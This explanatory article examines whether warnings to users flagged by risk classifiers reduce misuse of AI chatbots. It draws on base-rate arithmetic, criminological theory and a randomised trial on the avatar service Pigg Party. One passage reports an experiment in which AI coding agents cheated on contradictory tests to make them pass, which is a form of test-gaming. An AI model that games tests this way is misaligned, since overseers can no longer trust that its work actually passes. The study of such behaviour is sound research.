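# Do warnings to high-risk users reduce misuse of AI chatbots?

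## Misuse, risk scores and warnings

Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), forbid certain uses of their services and monitor conversations for violations. Automated systems flag users who seem likely to break the rules or seem to have broken them already. The companies warn some of these users that they forbid or monitor certain conduct, or that the user's own conduct is risky, but let them keep their access. Warnings are easy to send, and a company can warn users it has no grounds to ban.

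As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised trial testing whether warnings reduce misuse of a chatbot. *Reducing Sexual Predation and Victimization Through Warnings and Awareness among High-Risk Users* (Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi, 2025) describes the closest equivalent, a 2022 trial on Pigg Party, a Japanese service where people chat through avatars.

### What counts as misuse

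Misuse of a chatbot means using it for a purpose that the provider forbids. Each provider sets its own rules, so the category is wider than crime and less stable. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibits using the company's services for threats, fraud, weapons development, malicious hacking or the sexual exploitation of children. It also prohibits academic dishonesty, real-money gambling and unsolicited safety testing. A single count of "misuse" could therefore include both a student who cheats on an essay with ChatGPT and somebody who plans an attack with it.

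OpenAI has revised its rules many times since 2021, so counts of misuse from different years may not measure the same thing. Counts from different countries may also differ in what they measure. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), a paper on testing systems that detect misuse, notes that the moral and legal lines between benign, borderline and harmful content vary by culture, jurisdiction and period.

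Whether a request is misuse depends as much on its purpose as on its subject. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a detector for hacking requests. They treated writing a software patch as always harmless and deploying a worm as always harmful. Scanning a network fell in between, because security staff do it to find weaknesses in their own networks and attackers do it to find weaknesses in other people's, and the request may look much the same in either case.

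A violation is an act that breaks the provider's rules, and a recorded violation is one the provider detected. Providers can count only recorded violations, so the number of undetected ones is unknown.

### From conduct to a risk score

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to sort inputs into categories. OpenAI offers developers a free classifier that detects harmful content. The company trained it using expert labels, synthetic examples and real-world data stripped of identifying details, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). For each of 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence, it returns a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means greater confidence that the text or image contains that kind of content. The classifier also returns a yes-or-no flag.

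Such a score describes content and does not establish the user's intent. In an example OpenAI gives developers, a single frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. A chatbot's refusal to help with a weapon can also trigger a flag, because it mentions the weapon. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals and to avoid automatically blocking content based on them.

Classifiers are also more accurate for some kinds of content than others. In tests on text from September 2024, OpenAI reported scores of 0.950 for sexual content but 0.637 for threatening harassment. This common measure combines precision (the share of flagged items that belong in the category) with recall (the share of items in the category that the classifier catches) across all possible cut-offs, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

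Newer detectors can use the chatbot model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, instead of the text itself. Alfano and colleagues built one that updates a harm score after each word or piece of a word. In one harmful request that they plot, the score starts near zero and rises as the model processes the request.

A score for one message is a weak basis for judging whether to warn a person. From here on, "risk score" means a classifier's estimate of how likely a user is to commit a violation. This estimate has to draw on conduct over time because, as OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains, a message that seems harmless alone may belong to a worrying pattern within a long conversation or across several. Takano and colleagues used two weeks of Pigg Party records, showing who contacted whom and how active each player was, to estimate the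 probability of a violation the next day.

The provider flags everyone whose score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more misusers but also flags more innocent people. The Pigg Party team set its threshold at 0.95, the 99.9th percentile of scores, because the company wanted to disturb as few harmless players as possible. The median score was 0.32 and the 95th percentile was 0.85. Alfano and colleagues also chose their threshold to limit false alarms, flagging at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless sessions. At that threshold, the detector caught 93.1% of harmful passages.

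### Predicted and detected flags

A flagged user is one whose risk score or detected conduct passes the provider's threshold. That definition covers two quite different situations.

A predicted flag concerns a user who has not yet broken a rule, as far as the provider knows. All the Pigg Party flags were of this type, because Takano and colleagues excluded players whom the company had already penalised. They stress that the remaining high-risk players "have not yet actually acted in violation". A company cannot decently ban people for resembling offenders, but it can remind them of the rules. Even so, prediction is contentious. OpenAI bars its customers from using its services to predict whether an individual will commit a crime based solely on personal traits or profiling, though this rule does not cover the company's own monitoring.

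A detected flag concerns an act that has apparently already happened, and chatbot companies mostly describe their warnings in these terms. Anthropic states in *Safeguards warnings and appeals* that it warns users when it believes their prompts violate its policy. For business customers who connect to Claude through its programming interface, it ties warnings to thresholds of violating behaviour across the whole account. OpenAI says an account warning means that account activity "may conflict" with its rules, and that further violations may lead to closure.

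A warning conveys different information to users with predicted flags and users with detected flags. Someone with a predicted flag may learn that a rule exists or that anyone is watching, and the outcome to measure is whether they ever commit a first violation. If they are innocent, they may find the message puzzling or insulting. Someone with a correct detected flag already knows what they did. The warning shows them that the company noticed and carries a threat about next time, so the outcome to measure is whether they do it again. A warning might well work in one of these situations and fail in the other, which is a reason for caution in applying results from Pigg Party to chatbots, even apart from the differences between the services.

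In practice, detected misuse and predicted risk can be hard to separate. A flag for detected misuse may be mistaken, as when a villain in a novel explains a poisoning, and a provider may use past violations to calculate a score that predicts future ones.

### Why most flagged users may be innocent

A false positive is a flagged user who has not misused the service and would not do so. When misuse is rare, even an accurate classifier produces many false positives.

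Take a service with 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,000 would misuse it. A classifier catches 80% of the misusers and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It flags 800 misusers. It also flags 1% of the other 999,000 users, which is 9,990 people. Of the 10,790 flagged users, then, only 800 are misusers, or about 7%. In general, if *b* is the share of users who would misuse the service (the base rate), *s* the share of misusers that the classifier catches and *f* the share of other users that it wrongly flags, the share of flagged users who are misusers is

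*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With *b* = 0.001, *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.01, this gives 0.074. The next table uses invented figures to show how much the result changes with the threshold or the base rate.

| Case, for 1,000,000 users | Misusers flagged | Others flagged | Misusers among the flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 misusers; 80% caught, 1% of others flagged | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| Higher threshold: 50% caught, 0.1% of others flagged | 500 | 999 | 33.4% |
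| Original threshold, but 10,000 misusers | 8,000 | 9,900 | 44.7% |

The higher threshold cuts the number of innocent people flagged by nine-tenths, but it misses 500 misusers instead of 200. Warnings cannot directly stop misusers who are not flagged. At the lower threshold, even a message that stopped every misuser who received it would not reach the other 200.

The low share also explains much of the appeal of warnings. Closing 10,790 accounts to stop 800 people would be hard to defend, but sending 10,790 warnings might be acceptable, provided the wording does not accuse anyone and the other 9,990 people do not start avoiding legitimate uses.

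Real error rates are hard to find. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals. About one in ten appeals succeeded, and successful appeals came to less than 0.4% of bans. Neither figure is a false positive rate, because many people with a good case may never have appealed, and Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons that have little to do with misuse, such as sign-ups from countries it does not serve. The figures do show that Anthropic wrongly banned tens of thousands of accounts, even though a company has more reason to be careful with bans than with warnings.

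### Warnings among the other responses

A provider can warn a flagged user, and most of its other options affect the user's access.

The mildest response is refusal, where the model declines to answer or a separate filter blocks the answer. For cybersecurity requests to its GPT-5.5 model, OpenAI used a fast classifier to pick out anything on the subject and a slower model to judge the reply and block it if the risk was high. Refusal stops only one request, and the user can try another. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says that the usual response to problematic content on ChatGPT is either a block of this kind or a warning, with bans only for egregious behaviour in a very limited set of circumstances.

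Some restrictions are stronger than a warning but weaker than a ban. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards for a model with advanced hacking abilities, says the company refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk and has widened its monitoring of them. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will also be able to end chats in which a user appears to fixate on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats.

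Suspension removes a user's access temporarily, while closure removes it permanently. When OpenAI bans a user, it may also ban that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It reports apparent child sexual abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

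Not every user goes through these steps in order. OpenAI sends a warning first for only "some policy violations", and someone who plans a shooting may lose access immediately. The people who receive warnings after a detected violation are therefore a middle group, whose conduct was bad enough to flag but not bad enough to end the account. Evidence about warnings comes from this group, so we may learn little from it about the most dangerous users. Warned users may also face stricter refusals or closer monitoring, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the warning itself.

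### Why a trial needs a control group

Violations among flagged users may fall after a warning even if the warning has no effect, because companies tend to flag people when their conduct is at its worst, and a bad spell often passes by itself. Takano and colleagues saw this on Pigg Party, where violations peaked around the day the system listed a player and then fell steeply, whether or not the player received a message.

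Comparing warned users with unwarned ones is no better if staff choose whom to warn, since they will probably choose the people who worry them most. Random assignment removes that choice. The company uses one rule to identify high-risk users, then chance decides which of them receive the warning and which form a control group that receives none. With enough users, the two groups will start out roughly alike in age, habits and past conduct, and also in things nobody recorded, such as how determined each person is to cause harm. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials that is best known in medicine, treats this balance as usually the most important advantage of random assignment. Whatever makes violations fall without a warning affects both groups, so it cancels out of the comparison. The groups could still differ by luck, but because the assignment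 was random, researchers can calculate how likely a gap that large would be if the warning did nothing. If luck is an unlikely explanation, the warning is the remaining one, as long as the company has applied the same refusals, monitoring and account-closure rules to both groups and otherwise treated them alike.

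## What routine activity theory predicts about warnings

A randomised trial can show that warnings reduced violations on one service, but knowing why they worked helps in judging whether they would work on another. Takano and colleagues based the Pigg Party trial on routine activity theory, which explains crime by the opportunities that everyday life creates. They reasoned that the company running the service acts as a guardian, so a message that gives an impression of oversight should discourage violations. The theory supports this reasoning only when combined with theories of deterrence. Its predictions for chatbots also depend on what one considers the target of the misuse.

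### The theory and the trends it explained

The sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed the theory in *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* (1979). They wanted to explain why crime in the United States rose steeply during the 1960s even though poverty and unemployment, which many people saw as its causes, were falling.

Cohen and Felson attributed the rise in burglary to changes in daily life. More women were working or studying, more people lived alone, and people spent more time away from home, so more houses stood empty during the day. Households were also buying televisions and other electronic goods that were valuable and light enough to carry. Burglary could therefore rise even if the number of people willing to commit it stayed the same.

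Routine activity theory holds that a crime happens only when a motivated offender and a suitable target are in the same place at the same time and no capable guardian is there. The original theory covered only crimes in which the offender comes into direct physical contact with the person or property harmed.

Cohen and Felson judged a target's suitability by its value, visibility, accessibility, and inertia, meaning whatever makes it hard to carry off or overpower. A refrigerator has more inertia than a portable television. Hollis-Peel, Reynald and colleagues (2011), in *Guardianship for crime prevention*, point out that Cohen and Felson's 1979 paper never clearly defines "guardian", though it stresses how ordinary people protect one another and their property as they go about their day.

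### Who counts as a guardian

Felson later described guardians as people who prevent crime by their simple presence. He was thinking more of neighbours and passers-by than of police officers, who are seldom there when a crime occurs. Other researchers extended the idea to dogs, burglar alarms and pepper spray. Hollis-Peel and colleagues restrict it to people, defining guardianship as someone's "physical or symbolic presence" that deters a crime, intentionally or not. In their view, a security camera counts only if someone monitors it, because offenders take the camera as a sign that someone is watching.

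That definition doesn't fit chatbots well, since classifiers do much of the monitoring. If guardianship requires a human, a warning that mentions human reviewers should work better than one that mentions only automated checks. The reverse is also possible, because users may find it easier to believe that software reads every message than that staff do.

Hollis, Felson and Welsh (2013), in *The capable guardian in routine activities theory*, suggest that the most important mechanism of guardianship may be the offender's feeling that someone is watching and could notice. The case for warnings rests on this suggestion. A provider usually monitors conversations before and after it sends a warning, so the warning adds no guardian and changes only what the user believes. Without extra monitoring, a warning should achieve nothing if guardians prevent crime by stepping in, but it may work if they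 prevent it through the feeling of being watched. It might then work even on a service that monitors nobody, until users found out.

Existing research on guardians does not settle whether warnings work. Most of the earlier tests that Hollis-Peel and colleagues reviewed linked more guardianship with less crime. They also reviewed experiments and quasi-experiments on security guards, citizen patrols, place managers, monitored cameras and neighbourhood watch schemes. Almost all of these compared crime in whole areas before and after a scheme began, and in each case somebody had actually started watching. Takano and colleagues cite a study that comes closer to a warning, in which seeing a friend lose an account on an avatar service discouraged users from breaking the rules themselves. But those users had seen the company act, which is stronger evidence of enforcement than a message stating that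 it might.

Danielle Reynald, who co-wrote the 2011 review, measured guardianship by asking whether anyone is available, whether they supervise, and whether they intervene when necessary. A warning that follows a correct flag for detected misuse is some evidence of all three. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect an effect from that warning than from one based on predicted misuse.

In the 1990s, the American criminologist John Eck helped to divide guardianship into three roles. A guardian looks after a particular target, a handler keeps an eye on the offender, and a place manager looks after the place where a crime could happen (Elffers, 2023, *On Preventive Guardianship*). Handlers include parents, teachers and employers, and place managers include shopkeepers and landlords.

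An AI company most resembles a place manager, because it owns the service, makes the rules and wants the place to run smoothly. It gets little help from anyone else in preventing misuse. Miró-Llinares and Moneva (2020), in *Environmental Criminology and cybercrime*, note that online places allow more or less natural surveillance depending on how open they are and how many people pass through. A public forum has many onlookers, but a chatbot conversation usually includes only one human, so it lacks the passers-by who Felson thought did most of the guarding.

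When the company warns an individual user, it also acts partly as a handler. But handlers influence people who care what they think, and few users are likely to feel much attachment to a software company. The same warning should therefore work better if it comes from a school or employer that supplies the account. This would be fairly easy to test, since many organisations provide chatbots to their students or staff.

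### Who or what is the target?

On a chatbot, the user is the possible offender, and the provider's monitoring is the guardian, in the broad sense that includes managers and handlers. The target is harder to identify because misuse covers such different acts that no single target fits them all. The choice of target affects what a warning should achieve.

In routine activity theory, a target's suitability might correspond to how readily the model complies. A user who wants a phishing email has to get the model to write it, and safety training and refusals make that harder, as weight makes a television harder to steal. The theory calls this resistance inertia. On this view, misuse should rise when a company releases a more compliant model, even if users' intentions have not changed, just as burglary could rise when televisions became lighter. A warning does not change how readily the model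 complies and can only discourage the user from asking. It can therefore prevent the most misuse where the model would have complied. If the model refuses nearly every request of some kind, a warning may reduce the number of requests without much reducing the harm.

The target could instead be the material the user wants, such as working malware or instructions for making a poison. The effect of a warning then depends on how much the user values the material and whether it is available elsewhere. A user who can find the same instructions with a search engine loses little by giving up on the chatbot, so warnings should easily reduce these requests but would prevent little harm. If only the most advanced models can produce the material, a user who gives up may be unable to get it elsewhere. A successful warning would then prevent more harm, but the user also has more reason to persist.

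In fraud or the grooming of children, the natural target is a person outside the conversation. The chatbot is then a place where the offender prepares the crime, which happens elsewhere. Parents, banks and spam filters guard the victim, and a warning from the AI company does not strengthen any of them. A fraudster might heed the warning, stop using the chatbot and write the emails by hand. The company would then record fewer violations without any reduction in the number of victims.

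Pigg Party is a very different case because offenders and victims use the same service. The company could send its message both to players likely to commit violations and to players likely to suffer them, and Takano and colleagues expected it to work partly by making potential victims more careful. They predicted that these players would avoid the service at night, when most violations happened. An AI company cannot warn potential victims if it does not know whom a user plans to defraud. Any part of the Pigg Party effect that came from more cautious victims should not carry over to a chatbot.

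Some misuse has no obvious target, such as when a student breaks OpenAI's rules by having ChatGPT write an essay. Routine activity theory is a theory of predatory crime, so it fits fraud better than cheating or gambling.

### Do offenders and targets meet online?

In the 1979 theory, burglars and muggers have to go where their victims or loot are. Yar (2005), in *The Novelty of 'Cybercrime'*, asked how well a theory that depends on such meetings works where distance hardly matters. Online, an offender can reach people on other continents almost instantly, approach thousands of them at the same time and adopt an invented identity. Miró-Llinares and Moneva summarise two parts of the objection: virtual spaces are unstable and have no distances between them, and time online lacks the order it has in the physical world. If everyone is equally near everyone else at all hours, it is hard to say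 what it means for an offender and a target to converge.

Yar concluded that much of the theory carries over to online crime, but that online crime differs too much for the theory to be applied wholesale. Eleven years later, in *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime*, Leukfeldt and Yar (2016) were still asking whether the theory could serve as a framework for studying such crime.

In *Being Pursued Online* (2011), Reyns, Henson and Fisher defended a modified version of the theory, in which a network of devices brings people together even when they are not present at the same time. Miró-Llinares and Moneva give the example of a phishing email. The victim has to open it, just as a thief has to be where the goods are, but can do so long after it was sent. Reyns and colleagues tested their version on 974 college students and found that online guardianship was among the factors that helped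 predict who was cyberstalked. This supports using the theory online, but because the study concerns who becomes a victim, it gives little direct evidence about whether a warning would stop an offender.

Yar's objection is weak for a chatbot if the target is the model or the material, because the user, the model and the provider's monitoring are all present in one conversation, and the provider can record when each message arrived. But Cohen and Felson explained changes in crime by changes in how often offenders came across unguarded targets. A chatbot is available to nearly every user at every hour, so the frequency of contact cannot explain much, and differences in misuse must come mainly from the guardian, the model or the users.

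The objection is stronger if the target is a person elsewhere. A user may draft a fraudulent message with the chatbot and send it days later by another route. The provider sees only the draft, so it can guard against only one part of the crime. Yar's point about invented identities matters in either case, because a user who can open a new account under another name has less reason to fear a guardian that knows only the old one.

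### Opportunity or deterrence?

Cohen and Felson took criminal inclination "as given" and deliberately did not ask why some people want to commit crimes. As Yar explains, routine activity theorists suppose that there is no shortage of motives for breaking the law. Critics could therefore argue that the theory has no place for warnings. A warning does not change the opportunity for misuse, because the model is just as able to help and the user is monitored just as closely. It could only work by changing the user's mind. Its effect would then be better explained by deterrence theory, which holds that people avoid crime when they fear punishment, or by rational choice theory, which holds that offenders weigh likely gains against effort and risk.

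The criticism is partly right, but it doesn't distinguish between wanting to do something and deciding to do it. A fraudster who stops because he expects to be caught still wants the money. Felson's later account describes the guardian as someone whose presence reminds people that somebody is looking. This assumes that offenders notice a risk and respond to it, so a warning about monitoring fits the account. A message that describes the harm done to abused children, or that offers help to someone who wants to stop, is meant to change what the user wants. Routine activity theory doesn't predict whether such a message will succeed.

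Miró-Llinares and Moneva complain that researchers on online crime have treated these theories as separate explanations when they are more useful together. Situational crime prevention, developed by the British criminologist Ronald Clarke, combines them into practical measures. Some make a crime harder, as a lock does, some make it riskier, as a guard does, and others remove excuses, as posted rules do. A typical warning from an AI company removes an excuse by restating a rule, and makes misuse seem riskier by suggesting that the company is watching.

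An experiment on AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, shows why it helps to distinguish these effects. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models coding tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating. They told some of the agents that a human auditor, a guardian in the theory's terms, would review every change to a file. This message had no effect that survived a correction for the number of comparisons. When they later added a rule that the instructions took priority over the tests, the agents cheated in none of 280 attempts. The result is only suggestive for human users, since software agents have little in common with people who fear losing an account. The rule also resolved a real ambiguity in the task, whereas most fraudsters already know that fraud is not allowed.

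Ozer and Nti also cite the criminologist Daniel Nagin (2013) for a central finding of deterrence research, that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment. This gives some reason for optimism about warnings, because an AI company can credibly claim to check every message, even though it can seldom punish a user more severely than by closing an account. Threatening harsher penalties should add little by comparison.

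The emphasis on certainty also suggests how a warning could backfire. A user who has broken the rules twenty times might believe that the company notices about half of all violations. If the user then receives a first warning, they could infer that the company notices far fewer. They would also learn that the company responded, at least this time, with only a message.

### Predictions from perceived risk

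A simple model of the user's decision shows whom a warning could influence. Let *g* be what the user expects to gain from an act of misuse, *c* the cost of being caught, and *p* the user's own estimate of the chance of being caught. A user who weighs these up will go ahead if

*g* > *pc*.

If a warning raises the estimate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, it deters only users for whom *p*₁*c* < *g* ≤ *p*₂*c*. Users with less to gain would not have misused the service anyway, and users with more to gain will continue to misuse it.

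The next table gives an example with invented figures. Each user loses 100 points if caught, and the warning raises the perceived chance of being caught from 10% to 30%, so the expected loss rises from 10 points to 30. The last column shows what happens if the company sends no warning but installs a filter that users don't know about, which blocks 80% of forbidden requests.

| User | Gain from misuse | No warning | Warning | Unannounced filter |
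|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely tempted | 5 | Does not try | Does not try | Does not try |
| Tempted | 20 | Misuses the service | Stops | Tries; 1 request in 5 succeeds |
| Determined | 60 | Misuses the service | Misuses the service | Tries; 1 request in 5 succeeds |

Routine activity theory predicts that warnings will influence determined users least, if at all. A trial could test this by comparing users who have many past violations with users who have few. One reason to doubt the prediction is a police trial, cited by Takano and colleagues, in which home visits reduced offending even among people with long criminal records. However, a police visit is much more alarming than a message on a screen.

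How much users lose if caught matters as much as how likely they are to be caught. If users can replace a closed account in five minutes, they might lose 10 points instead of 100. The warning then raises the expected loss from 1 point to 3, and all three users in the table misuse the service with or without the warning. Warnings should therefore work better on users whose accounts are expensive, tied to a verified identity or full of saved work.

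Warnings should have the largest effect on users who thought their conversations were private, because users who already assume the company reads everything learn nothing from being told so. If warnings work by making users feel watched, a warning about fraud should also reduce other violations, since the company watches for those too. If warnings work by teaching a rule, a warning about fraud should reduce only fraud.

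Takano and colleagues predicted that the effect would fade because people forget what they have learned. But they noted that messages about hate speech and saving energy had fairly lasting effects in some other experiments. Experience could also weaken a warning. Each time users break the rules and get no response, they have a little more reason to think nobody is watching, so the effect should last longer on a service that detects violations reliably. The effect fades if the gap between warned and unwarned users closes, even if violations are falling in both groups.

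Blocking works differently, because it makes the target harder to exploit. Criminologists call this target hardening, and Hollis-Peel and colleagues distinguish it from guardianship. In the table, the filter stops four in five of the determined user's requests, even though that user doesn't know about it. The number of attempts stays the same, but fewer succeed. Once users discover the filter, some will also stop trying. The tempted user's expected gain drops from 20 points to 4, below the expected cost of 10, while the determined user's drops from 60 to 12, which still makes an attempt worthwhile. A study that counts attempts could therefore miss most of a filter's effect, at least at first, whereas a warning that works should reduce both attempts and successes.

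### Habituation and defiance

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated message, as when people stop noticing cookie notices on websites. If this happens with warnings, the first should have the largest effect, and longer gaps between warnings should help preserve that effect. The Pigg Party system left out players it had listed in the previous nine days, partly for this reason.

Later warnings can stop a smaller share of recipients than the first even if nobody becomes habituated. Suppose that half of all misusers stop for good after one warning and the other half ignore every warning. The first warning stops 50% of the people who receive it, but the second stops nobody because it goes only to those who ignored the first. Takano and colleagues had this problem on Pigg Party, where they could not tell habituated players from persistent ones.

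Users may also conclude that the warnings are a bluff if several arrive and nothing else happens. This looks like habituation but calls for a different remedy. New wording or a new design should get someone who has stopped noticing the warnings to read them again. But someone who has read them all and decided that the company never acts on them will respond only when it does, for example by suspending the account.

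Habituation and disbelief can make a warning ineffective, and defiance can make it harmful. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman argued in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance* (1993) that punishment can provoke more crime when people consider it unfair, feel little bond with whoever imposes it, and respond to the stigma with pride instead of shame. A warning is much milder than a criminal penalty, but chatbot users can easily meet some of these conditions. Many have no bond with the provider, and users flagged by mistake have good reason to consider a warning unfair.

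Even rare defiance could matter, because so many flagged users may be innocent. In the earlier example of a service with a million users, the classifier flagged 800 misusers and 9,990 other people. Suppose a warning stops 10% of the misusers (80 people) but annoys 1% of the others (about 100 people) into breaking a rule they would otherwise have kept. The number of misusers then rises by about 20. The harm might still fall, since an annoyed user testing the chatbot's limits probably does less damage than a fraudster would have done without the warning. Researchers could not detect this by counting violations unless they also recorded how serious they were.

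Deterrence and defiance imply different wording. If warnings work through fear of detection, the message should state plainly that the company has noticed the user's conduct or is watching it. If resentment is the greater danger, the message should avoid accusing anybody and explain why it was sent. Takano and colleagues chose an indirect message for Pigg Party to avoid branding players as predators or victims. They later suggested that the indirect wording might partly explain why the warnings had no clear effect on men.

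## The randomised trial on Pigg Party

In 2022, Takano and colleagues tested warnings on Pigg Party, a service owned by the Japanese internet company CyberAgent. Flagged women who received a message later committed fewer recorded violations than flagged women who did not, and the difference lasted about twelve weeks. Flagged men showed no clear change. The drop among women in the first two weeks is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence is weaker for most of the other findings and for the researchers' explanation of them.

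### The service and its rules

Players on Pigg Party dress up an avatar, visit other people's rooms and talk there, which the researchers call avatar chat. They can also invite friends to direct-message groups of 2 to 15 people. Most players are female and most are teenagers, though the reported percentages differ. *Synchronization of Online Social Rhythms via Avatar Communications* (2022) gives 61% female and 65% teenagers, while *Network-distance decay of perceived online social support* (2026) gives 65% female and 61% teenagers.

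CyberAgent's moderators look for signs of sexual grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust for sexual purposes. The trial counted violations such as asking for or sharing personal information, asking for a date, requesting sexual photos and making sexual remarks. A girl who gives her address to a man she met in a room commits a violation. Takano and colleagues point out that violators are not always predators, giving the example of a child whom an adult manipulates into sending photos. Fewer violations could mean that adults approached fewer children, or that children answered more carefully.

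Such approaches are common. Toriumi's final report on the project that developed the trial's risk model, *未成年者のネットリスクを軽減する社会システムの構築*, describes a survey of 5,845 Japanese high-school students. Of these students, 18.7% had received a message about meeting from a stranger online, and 11.5% had been asked by one for a photo of themselves. Toriumi's team also interviewed CyberAgent and two other companies about the internet-safety lessons they offered to schools. None of the three measured whether the lessons made children behave more safely, so a trial with a control group was a considerable improvement.

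### How the system chose players

CyberAgent divided all Pigg Party players at random into two groups. Every day from 13 February to 30 June 2022, the same system listed up to 100 players in each group who seemed most likely to commit a violation and up to 100 who seemed most likely to suffer one. Some players were on both lists. Listed players in one group received a warning message, and those in the control group received no message. In total, the system listed 12,842 players in the warned group and 12,844 in the control group, many of them more than once. The groups were very similar in avatar age and gender.

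The system relied on who was in contact with whom. It did not read what players wrote, because Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communication. Nishiguchi, Toriumi and Takano's *非テキストデータを利用したSNS上の誘い出しユーザ検知* (2024) describes the model, which treats players as points in a network and contacts as lines between them. It uses five such networks: avatar chats, direct messages, comments, follows and likes. For each one, a graph attention network (a neural network that learns about each point from its neighbours and gives some neighbours more weight than others) estimates who is likely to break the rules. A second program combines the five estimates. The model also uses details such as avatar age and gender, number of friends and time since joining.

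The result is a probability of a violation for each relationship. The system ranked players by the sum of their probabilities above 0.95. A player with one relationship at 0.97 scored 0.97, while a player with ten relationships at 0.90 scored 0. Takano and colleagues wanted to find people with at least one very risky relationship rather than people with many slightly risky ones.

The model's AUC was 0.87, which means that 87% of the time it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen player who goes on to commit a violation than to one who does not. According to Toriumi, an earlier version reached an AUC of 0.932 on data from October 2020. Toriumi's team then checked the system on about 2,000 players and found that those with higher predicted risk committed more violations.

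The May 2025 preprint and the 29 June 2025 journal version contain the same results but describe the model's training differently. According to the preprint, Takano and colleagues trained the model on violations from the week before the prediction date. According to the journal version, they used violations from the week after. A model trained on past violations might be better at recognising recent offenders than at predicting new ones. That would affect who was on the lists, but it should not bias the comparison between the groups, because Takano and colleagues used the same model to select both.

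The system left out players who had logged in on fewer than three of the previous seven days and players who had already been penalised. The trial therefore provides no evidence about warning known offenders.

### One message for likely offenders and likely victims

The message began, "Your way of playing may involve you in trouble." It said it was sent to people whose use of the service resembled that of players who had been in trouble before. It listed three rules: do not disclose or ask for contact details, addresses or the location of a school or workplace; do not promise to meet in person; and do not send pictures of yourself. It also named Toriumi and the University of Tokyo as co-developers of the algorithm, because the Japanese public readily accepts universities' use of data.

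Everyone on either list received this message because the researchers could not tell predators from victims. Predators therefore received what looked like safety advice, with no mention of a penalty. The message told players not to send pictures of themselves, but any rule against asking for pictures would have been in the full rules, which it linked to.

Publicity during the trial also presented the system as protection for victims. The University of Tokyo's April 2022 press release, *鳥海研究室にて開発した犯罪被害リスク検知AIシステムが「ピグパーティ」で試験運用を開始*, describes a system that finds users at high risk of being lured and educates them, and it quotes the opening of the message. Players in the control group could have learned about the system from this publicity, which would make the warning look less effective than it was.

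When players start their first conversation, Pigg Party shows them all a general notice that it monitors conversations. The control group had therefore seen this notice too, so the trial measured the effect of adding a personal reminder. The effect might be larger for a chatbot company that mentions monitoring only in its terms of service, because its users are less likely to know about the monitoring already.

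The University of Tokyo's ethics committee decided that its review did not apply to the data analysis because it considered the analysis to have no impact on players. That is reasonable for an analysis of existing records. The same argument would be weak for the experiment itself, which was meant to change players' behaviour. The experiment also withheld a safety message from thousands of people whom the system had classified as likely victims, many of them probably children. In the trial's favour, nobody yet knew whether the message would help, all players could read CyberAgent's page about grooming, and nobody lost posts or an account because of the experiment.

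### Results over 24 weeks

The table shows how much lower the rate was in the warned group than in the control group, counting from the day the system listed each player. A negative figure means the warned group did worse. The p-value, in brackets, is the probability of a gap at least that large if the warning had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

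| Days after listing | Violations by women | Violations by men | Women as victims, direct messages | Women as victims, avatar chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | 21.6% (0.0003) | 10.8% (0.091) | 26.5% (0.026) | 11.1% (0.0023) |
| 15–28 | 15.8% (0.021) | −8.4% (0.23) | 17.3% (0.22) | 11.1% (0.0058) |
| 29–56 | 11.2% (0.032) | −0.5% (0.93) | 3.8% (0.76) | 4.1% (0.17) |
| 57–84 | 14.4% (0.0061) | 1.8% (0.73) | 17.9% (0.13) | 8.4% (0.0063) |
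| 85–112 | 5.2% (0.37) | −9.9% (0.081) | 7.5% (0.58) | 5.9% (0.069) |
| 113–140 | 8.1% (0.15) | 4.2% (0.45) | 9.7% (0.48) | 6.5% (0.053) |
| 141–168 | 5.7% (0.36) | 4.2% (0.47) | 10.8% (0.47) | 7.4% (0.031) |

The warning significantly reduced women's violations through day 84. After that, the estimated reductions were too small to distinguish from zero. Warned women were also less likely to be victims, in direct messages for the first two weeks and in avatar chat for four of the seven periods. Men showed no significant change in any period, either as violators or as victims.

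The warning did not noticeably drive players away. In the two weeks after listing, women used chat or direct messages on an average of 5.4 days in the warned group and 5.5 in the control group. For men, the averages were 5.8 and 5.7 respectively. This matters because companies may hesitate to send warnings if they expect to lose customers.

Takano and colleagues do not publish the number of violators, but the effect size and p-value allow a rough estimate. By this estimate, about 480 women in the control group and 375 in the warned group had a recorded violation in the first two weeks. If each woman counts once, that is about 5.8% and 4.5%, or one fewer violator for every 80 women warned. The same method gives about 9% for men in the control group. So more than nine in ten of the players the system ranked as most dangerous or most endangered had no recorded violation in the next two weeks.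 Some were listed only as likely victims, and moderators no doubt missed some violations, but many of these players were probably false positives.

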